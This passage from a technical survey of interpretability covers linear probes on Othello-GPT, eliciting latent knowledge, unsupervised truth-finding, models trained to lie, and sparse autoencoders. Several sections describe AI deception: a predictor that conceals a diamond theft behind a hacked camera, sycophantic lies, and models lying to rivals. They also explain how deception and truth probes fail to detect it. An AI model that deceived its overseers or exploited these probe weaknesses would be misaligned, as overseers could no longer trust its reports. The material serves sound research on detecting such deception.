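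A nonlinear probe needs only two hidden neurons to overcome this. The sum ReLU(p + r) + ReLU(−p − r) is 2 if p and r are equal, meaning the disc is black, and 0 if they differ, meaning it is white. The probe can therefore combine two variables that the network keeps separate. Its high accuracy shows that the colour can be computed from the activation, but the network itself may never compute it. Comparing the network with an untrained one doesn't settle whether it does, because the untrained network doesn't compute who owns each disc, so the probe has nothing to combine.

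The linear probe failed because of its labels, though the failure was also easy to misread as a sign that the network stored the board in a complicated form. A linear colour probe trained on all turns together fails because the same direction stands for black on one turn and white on the next. On black's turns, "black" and "mine" are the same label, so a linear colour probe trained on those turns alone should do as well as an ownership probe. When a linear probe fails, a researcher should therefore consider other labels before concluding that the information is missing or nonlinear.

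Nanda and colleagues add that whether a representation counts as linear can depend on which variable we treat as natural. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which Newton's law uses.

Researchers found another useful variable in Othello-GPT by probing for whether the latest move had flipped a disc. An ordinary description of the board doesn't include this, but linear probes read it well from the middle layers onwards. Even with good labels, separate probes for each square can miss structure, since they treat "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) instead treats the square and its contents as separate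 concepts that the network combines. In all these cases, people could supply the labels once they had thought of the concepts, but that may not be possible for every concept in a model.

### Changing the board inside the network

Both teams used interventions to test whether the network relies on the board that their probes recovered. Li and colleagues stopped the network partway through its computation and adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for one chosen square switched to a disc of the other colour. They repeated this at each later layer, because later layers also use information from before the change. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed.

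Across 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without changing the activations. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have learned the right answers for these boards from its training games, so this is strong evidence that it uses a representation of the board to choose moves.

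Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one fixed vector to the activation at each layer. To turn "yours" into "mine", they added the direction that their linear probe had learned for "mine". This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and left an average of 0.02 errors.

These interventions alone don't show which labels are right. The player to move is fixed at any position, so changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner. That explains why Li and colleagues could control the network through a probe trained on the less suitable labels. The case for ownership is that it describes the network more simply. One "mine" vector per square works on every turn, whereas a "black" vector would have to reverse after each move. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads (the parts of a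 network that bring in information from earlier positions) that drew only on every second move, and so only on one player's moves.

The network also does not seem to keep a second copy of the board in some other linear form. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear probes for ownership were 99.4% accurate at one layer. After the researchers removed the directions these probes used, newly trained probes were only 33% accurate, no better than choosing among three labels at random.

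### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A linear colour probe with an accuracy of about 75% looks like a partial success. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that such a score means little without two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a predictor can reach from simple information about the input, without the computation that the researcher is interested in. The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

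(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello the ceiling is 1, because the moves completely determine the board. Garg computed the floor by training predictors on which player had placed each disc and how many moves ago. They had no information about which discs had since flipped, so the headroom measures what a network gains by keeping track of flips. Garg then probed the original Othello-GPT again on 1,000 new games:

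| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, colour | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, colour | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear, ownership | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear colour probe did worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks them. That predictor was nonlinear, which could give it an advantage over a linear probe, but a linear predictor with the same information still reached 0.76. The ownership probe closed nearly all of the gap between the predictor that ignores flips and a perfect score, which is good evidence that the network tracks flips and stores the result linearly.

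Garg's nonlinear colour probe was less accurate than the one Li and colleagues trained, probably because it had fewer training examples. The linear ownership probe reached 0.986 with the same limited data. This fits the explanation that a colour probe has to learn an extra step itself.

The share of headroom a probe recovers depends heavily on the choice of floor. Using only the move number and the square's position lowers the floor to 0.62, and the same linear colour probe then recovers 33% of the headroom instead of −30%. Garg therefore recommends choosing the floor before looking at the probe's score, or reporting results for several floors.

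Floors also change the interpretation of some well-known results on language models. Probes trained to predict the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of a chatbot's user were 94 to 98% accurate, but Garg could predict the same attributes with 92 to 98% accuracy from the words and letter sequences in the conversations alone. By contrast, a probe for whether statements are true, trained on comparisons of numbers, was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation, while a predictor based on wording was at chance.

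### Probes that succeed for the wrong reason

A flexible probe can also score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

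A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% accurate on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A nonlinear probe was 97.3% accurate on parts of speech but 92.8% accurate on the random labels, for a selectivity of 4.5. With 10 hidden neurons instead of 1,000, the nonlinear probe kept its accuracy on parts of speech, and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second. The first layer's higher accuracy may come from information about which word is present, which helps a probe memorize.

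Critics have questioned whether random labels are a fair comparison. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for the control task is therefore simply to memorize each word's label, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must be due entirely to the probe. On the selectivity measure, the paper's own probing method appeared to be the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

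Control tasks would also be little help with the Othello colour probe. They detect a probe's capacity to memorize, but multiplying p by r takes just two hidden neurons, so a small nonlinear probe could have high selectivity and still compute the colour rather than read it from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead measures how long a message must be to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score. This measure seems better suited to Othello, where colour should need a longer message than ownership.

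Even a simple probe may detect something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes, for example, that a probe for grammatical categories could rely on which word is present. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how well a probe can perform using only such correlations. For each of 148 visual concepts, they collected images that a first probe had wrongly classified as containing the concept. They then trained a second probe to separate these images from other images without the concept.

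The second probe never saw an example of the concept in training, but it recognized the concept in new images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probe. The two probes' directions were also fairly similar. Generated images suggested that the "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and that the "building" probe often relied on the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because they tend to show sky in outdoor photographs.

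The 74% probably overstates the role of background, since a first probe for horses might also mistake cows for horses. A second probe trained on cows could recognize horses by their legs and fur, which is a less serious error than recognizing them by the grass. Either way, a probe's accuracy is weak evidence that its direction represents the concept in its label.

### Information that the model does not use

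In Othello-GPT, Hazineh and colleagues found information that probes could read but the network did not use. Linear probes were most accurate near the end of the network, but changing the board representation in the last two layers did not affect the predicted move. They suggest that the network chooses its move using the representation in the middle layers, and that the later copy is left over. Linear probes could also read the board from single-layer networks they trained, but interventions showed that these networks did not use it to choose moves.

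A model may also rely only partly on a variable that a probe finds. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the legal moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. The network probably has some shortcut for positions with few empty squares. Changing its representation of the board still changed its predictions in these positions, so the shortcut does not entirely replace that representation.

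Language models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one setting, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance. The activations evidently contained the correct answer, but it did not determine the output.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a similar test to a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split the probe's direction into dictionary features. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing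 random ones changed 1%. So even an accurate probe can combine information that the model uses with information that has little effect on its answers.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the activation that corresponded to the objects, but replacing those parts did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. Those layers may hold the count in a form that the probes could not read, or they may hold some intermediate quantity that nobody had labeled.

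## Whether a probe trained on human labels finds the model's own concept

The rules of Othello determine who owns each disc, so researchers could check their probes on any position. In other cases they can check only some of the answers. For example, researchers have to train a probe for whether a plan is safe on plans that people can judge, but the probe is most needed for plans that people can't judge. Two very different probes may perform equally well on every case that anyone can test.

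### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A neural network, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the actions whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, while the footage still looks fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the replacement or the tampering in some form.

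Researchers could read this information by training a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" from the predictor's activations. A probe is a very small reporter. They would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones.

This training could produce a direct translator, which finds where the predictor represents the diamond's location and converts that into an answer. It could also produce a human simulator, which uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

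| Case | Footage shows | Diamond | Training label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No break-in | Diamond | In the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | Gone | No | No | No |
| Theft behind a hacked camera | Diamond | Gone | None | No | Yes |

Both reporters match every training label, so both have zero training loss. Their answers differ only when people are fooled, which is when the diamond's owner most needs the right answer. If someone mistakenly labels a hidden theft "yes", the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

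Training on harder cases doesn't remove the problem. Someone could stage thefts that would fool other people and then label them correctly. These examples would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more science, but a theft might still rely on something those people don't understand.

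One contest proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* involves two worlds with identical footage, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the proposal is to reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter's answers could also depend on a difference between the worlds that has nothing to do with the diamond.

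### Why unfamiliar concepts are harder to translate

Suppose a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "abroad", while the predictor represents what is at each point in space. The direct translator has to find the diamond among these points and select the description that fits its position. If the predictor represents only atoms, the translator also needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms are diamonds. If it represents only physical fields, the translator needs a further rule for finding the atoms.

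Researchers can penalize complexity so that training favours simpler reporters. This favours the direct translator if the predictor's concepts are close to human ones, because it only has to locate a few of them, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But as the predictor becomes larger and less familiar, the direct translator gets more complicated, while the human simulator does not, because its complexity depends only on people. Eventually the human simulator is simpler, and the penalty favours the wrong reporter. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the direct translator may stay simple enough to avoid this.

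Penalizing computation time seems more promising because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's computations, while a human simulator has to make inferences from the footage again. Christiano and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears if the training cases are so easy that simulating a person takes little time, but they think a well-chosen dataset might preserve it.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe a plausible case where it fails, without estimating how likely that case is. They were unsure whether differences in concepts made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning, but it could still act as a human simulator if the model already represents what a person would conclude, which seems likely for a language model trained on human writing.

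### Searching for truth without labels

Researchers could avoid copying human judgements by training a probe without human labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turn each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and record a language model's activation for each. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word.

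A linear probe assigns the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could make it zero by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term, on the right, penalizes any pair in which neither probability is close to zero. The loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 if the probe gives both texts 0.5, 1 + 0 = 1 if it gives both 0, and 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 if it gives one 0.9 and the other 0.1. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

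CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after correcting for bias towards one answer, and a linear probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. This hardly affected most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on UnifiedQA rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so CCS was evidently not just predicting the model's answer.

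However, many things other than truth satisfy the same conditions, as Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe that gives p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two terms of its loss are

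[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0 and min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence term is zero because either h or 1 − h is always zero. This probe has a perfect loss, but it sorts questions by their number of words. Farquhar and colleagues also proved, using a slightly corrected version of the loss, that any CCS probe can be turned into one that has the same loss but sorts the questions in any other way.

The proofs don't show that a linear probe can express all these properties or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead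 identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

In a more realistic version, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, which they had also chosen at random. The methods predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, example questions showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would give about new companies, although the prompt didn't include her answer. The simpler methods still mostly gave the correct answer.

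Probes trained with labels did well in these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their last word, and implicitly assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. This assumption can easily fail, as "Banana" and "Shed" show.

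The experiments with Alice are more worrying, because a probe that predicts a character's opinion is a kind of human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem, since a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, and predicting internet text requires a model to represent what many different people believe. They acknowledge that the probe may have detected only whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text, which would be a less interesting explanation for the results with inserted opinions. With an instruction-tuned model, they had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result.

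### Models trained to give false answers

To test whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers while its activations contain the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training eight language models on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic error if it mentioned Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 30 + 45 = 85 and rejects 30 + 45 = 75.

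Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's contexts. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true example higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe almost always scores the false example higher.

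The best method, a linear probe on contrast pairs, scored 0.79. A probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between false and truthful behaviour. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89% of the gap. This is good evidence that a probe can find the correct answer even when the model's output is wrong.

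Probes in the middle layers usually followed the correct answer, but probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on ordinary test questions as the probe in the best layer. This rule doesn't require examples of false answers.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it can also be trained on questions that people can't label, but it recovered only 15% when trained on every question, including Bob's hard ones.

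The models may also have been unusually easy to probe. Mallen and colleagues mostly trained a small set of added weights, and when they retrained all the weights instead, the share recovered by the best method fell from 76% to 69%. Bob's errors follow simple rules, so they are only a rough substitute for the mistakes of someone fooled by a complicated plan. Researchers still use similar designs. *Telling FIBS* (2026), for example, includes models that answer wrongly only if the prompt begins with a trigger such as a man's first name or a formal greeting.

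Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect false answers without finding the right ones, by measuring how far the probes' outputs differed from their usual pattern on Alice's easy questions. This method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. It could be useful for unfamiliar concepts, but it detects only that something is unusual.

### Do truth probes work in new settings?

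Researchers disagree about how well truth probes work across tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task mostly fail on others and that their directions have little in common. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), however, reports that on a collection of exam questions, probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

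Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both may be right. They trained probes on the language model Llama-3.3-70B, using true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

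They also failed when the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies in this setting because the user had asked for false ones, so the labels for honesty, which usually match those for truth, were the opposite. A probe trained on these labels scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, perhaps partly because it had learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

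A probe trained on all the settings together did well on all of them, so a shared direction existed, but the narrower training sets had not been enough to find it. It's less clear that the model uses this direction. In a smaller model, adding directions specific to one kind of statement slightly strengthened the preference for correct answers on average, while adding the shared direction slightly weakened it.

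*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) also attributes poor transfer to narrow training data. Deception probes scored above 0.96 on clean tests but did much worse when the data changed. Probes trained on a variety of writing styles averaged about 0.98 on styles they had not seen. Good transfer can be misleading, though. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have detected the surface structure of the answers.

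*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how the choice of training cases can cause such failures. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained on those cases could learn to detect either one.

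Jayabahu trained a version of the language model Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained on ally cases scored 0.006 on rival cases in the final layer, ranking them almost perfectly backwards, as a probe for the expected answer would. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, so the low score didn't mean that the model had stopped representing the truth. Testing on more ally cases might not reveal the problem. With another model, two probes with perfect scores on ally cases scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival cases.

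The bit depends on the expected answer and the type of listener, just as a disc's colour in Othello depends on its owner and the player to move. A linear probe can't combine the two, so the activations must also contain information that makes the bit linearly readable. That information could be just a copy of the prompt. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, probes could still read it in the later layers, but none of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably in that version. The remedy also requires labelled examples of lies, which researchers won't have for a kind of deception nobody has caught.

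### Concepts without an answer key

In all these experiments, the researchers could check the probe's answers against the correct ones, even for "hard" questions such as sums with larger numbers. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues could also check their result in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), where they trained a model to give hints about a secret word and then recovered the word from its activations. Every concept had a human name, and the models had learned from human text.

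The experiments therefore test whether a probe finds the truth or some other familiar variable. Where they succeeded, a single direction was enough to read the answer, so the direct translator was about as simple as possible. No one has yet tested Christiano and colleagues' harder case, in which the translation is longer than a simulation of a person. A test would need a model whose variables differ greatly from human ones, and a question about those variables that people can still check. Othello-GPT is only a mild example of such a model, since one multiplication converts ownership into colour.

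Even the labels for such a test could be disputed. Farquhar and colleagues point out that we have no well-defined way to establish what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think the model knows.

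## What a sparse autoencoder recovers without labels

A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels, so it chooses its directions using a formula. Whether the resulting dictionary lists the model's own concepts depends on how well the formula captures what makes a direction one of those concepts.

### The training objective

A standard SAE has an encoder, which converts an activation x into a list of strengths f with one number per dictionary entry, and a decoder, which uses the strengths to rebuild the activation. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write them as

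f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and training sets the weight tables W_e and W_d and the vectors b_e and b_d. Each column of W_d is the direction of one entry. Because of the ReLU, each entry is either off or has a positive strength. The decoder multiplies each active entry's direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds the constant b_d.

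Training reduces the average over many activations of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths times λ, a number the researcher chooses, and it penalizes heavy use of the dictionary. All directions have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate strengths. If an activation extends 5 units along one entry's direction and λ is 1, the loss (5 − f)² + f is lowest at f = 4.5. A TopK SAE avoids this by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero, so its loss is the squared error alone. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies this kind of SAE to a model trained on neural recordings. Later variants include BatchTopK, which selects the largest strengths across a batch of inputs so that some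 inputs can use more entries than others, and JumpReLU, which learns the threshold above which an entry becomes active.

All these versions reward accurate reconstruction from few active entries. Their formulas include neither human meaning nor anything the model computes in later layers. This helps with unfamiliar concepts, since a direction can enter the dictionary without having a name. But a direction can also enter just because it helps reconstruct activations from fewer entries, even if it isn't a concept for people or for the model.

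The objective also favours common concepts. Omitting a concept adds roughly p × a² to the average error, where p is the fraction of inputs that contain it and a is its typical strength. Omitting a concept found in one input in ten therefore adds about 10,000 times as much error as omitting an equally strong one found in one in 100,000.

### Feature splitting and absorption

The preference for few active entries can produce the wrong dictionary even if the model stores every concept as a direction. Suppose a layer with two neurons stores "dog" along (1, 0) and "golden retriever" along (0, 1). A golden retriever is also a dog, so it produces the activation (1, 1), while any other dog produces (1, 0). One dictionary contains the model's two directions. Another keeps (1, 0) but replaces (0, 1) with (0.71, 0.71), which points at the activation for golden retrievers and so can represent it with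 one active entry instead of two.

| Input | Activation | Strengths with the model's directions | Strengths with the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other dog | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Golden retriever | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries can rebuild both activations. But for a golden retriever the penalty is 2λ with the model's directions and 1.41λ with the replacement, so training favours the replacement. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would favour it too, because none of the model's directions can rebuild (1, 1) on its own.

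The "dog" entry is now inactive for golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the narrower entry has taken over part of the broader concept. Every passage that activates the "dog" entry would still be about dogs, so a reader would probably label the entry "dog" and miss the exception.

Feature splitting occurs when several narrow entries in a larger dictionary replace a broad one. If every breed had its own direction and the dictionary had enough room, each breed's entry could absorb "dog", leaving no general entry. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. With the paper's new training method, the smallest dictionary had one entry for golden retrievers, while a dictionary four times as large had six related entries, for features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies.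 Two ordinary SAEs kept almost the same retriever entry at both sizes. So the number of concepts that "golden retriever" seems to contain depends on the size of the dictionary and on how researchers train it.

A reader can group the six entries under a heading she already knows, and she can find the gap in "dog" by testing that entry on labelled pictures of dogs. She has no such heading or labels for an unfamiliar concept, so she might study one fragment of it without realizing there are others.

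### Tests with a known answer

Board games let researchers check an SAE's dictionary against facts that the model had to infer. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and another 500 on a similar network for chess. The chess network had learned from the written moves of 16 million human games, and it predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. The researchers wrote programs to label each chess position with 768 properties (one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares). The programs also labeled strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

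The coverage score takes the F1 score of the dictionary entry that best detects each property and averages these across properties. F1 combines precision (how often the property is present when the entry is active) with recall (how often the entry is active when the property is present). A second score measures whether a person could reconstruct the board from the dictionary. It uses only entries that were at least 95% precise for some property in 1,000 games, and tests them on another 1,000.

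Some entries corresponded to chess concepts. One was active when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. Many others tracked only surface properties, such as which symbols appeared in the record of the game. The entries for chess concepts are good evidence that an SAE trained without labels can recover concepts that a model has inferred.

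The scores still depend on human labels, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. A perfect detector for a concept outside their list adds nothing to coverage. Labels that use different variables from the model's can also lower the score. The paper describes the Othello properties as a black or white disc on each square. An entry that detected "D3 is mine" perfectly would be right about "D3 is black" only on black's turns, giving an F1 of about 0.5. It would look like a mediocre detector for the same reason the linear colour probes did.

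The assumption that few concepts are present at once may also fit games poorly. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello network with 128 neurons per layer sometimes had close to 128 active dictionary entries. Bricken and colleagues' language-model dictionaries typically had 10 to 20 for a layer of 512 neurons. The assumption may therefore fail in some of the systems where unfamiliar concepts seem most likely, those that learn from something other than human text.

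In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided human labels by making their own activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them together with varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation. They measured recovery by how closely the nearest dictionary entry matched each true direction.

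When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A TopK SAE matched 99.9% of them. The researchers then made some directions far more common than others, as they expect in real models. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

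Reconstruction can be this good because a few common directions account for most of the variance. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 9% account for roughly 60%. Some directions were hard to find because they were rare. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the difference, since none of the directions had a human meaning. But an unfamiliar concept that matters only in unusual situations would also be rare.

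The concepts in this test occurred independently, unlike real ones, but Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder. Results also vary a great deal between artificial settings. Choi and colleagues ran similar tests in 768 dimensions and found that ordinary SAEs did well if there were relatively few directions and all were about equally common. With around 9,000 equally common directions, the average similarity between true and recovered directions was 0.78 for a standard SAE but only 0.23 for TopK, the type that had done best in the other test. Nobody knows which of these settings is closest to a real language model.

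### Random baselines

There is no list of true concepts for real models, so researchers judge dictionaries indirectly. They measure explained variance, how well a language model can predict an entry's activity from a short description, and how well a single entry detects a labelled concept such as sentiment. They also test whether changing the entries can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

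Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE does on these measures when parts of it stay random. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 entries, with about 160 active at a time. In one baseline, the entries' directions stayed random throughout training. In a second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so the inputs that activate each entry were largely fixed before training.

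| Measure | Fully trained | Directions nearly fixed | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one entry | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Descriptions of the entries were also about as accurate when the directions were nearly fixed (0.88) as with full training (0.90). The researchers conclude that good scores on these measures don't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs.

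The criticism is sound, but the paper's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline does so on every measure. Across all the paper's experiments, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detecting concepts and in 20 of 30 on changing facts.

The "nearly fixed" baseline can also learn more than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The baseline's encoder is fully trained and determines which passages activate an entry, so it is not surprising that people or language models can describe those passages. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the entries had description scores above 0.7.

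In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the weights of the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations of randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, descriptions of the SAE entries were about as accurate as those for the trained models. When they instead gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, the accuracy scores fell almost to chance.

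A likely explanation is that a random network still receives the same vector each time a word appears. An SAE can therefore learn an entry for that word, and a language model can describe the entry correctly. Heap and colleagues found that entries from the random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, at every layer. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

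An SAE finds sparse structure whether it comes from the text or from what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE might describe a random network accurately, since even a random network preserves some structure in its input. They also note that Karvonen and colleagues' chess SAEs did far better on trained networks than on random ones, perhaps because a list of moves doesn't already separate the useful concepts as words do. Comparing a model with a random network requires no labels, so it could help in the search for unfamiliar concepts. A dictionary entry unlike any from the random network is more likely to reflect something the model has learned.

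### Dictionaries that change from run to run

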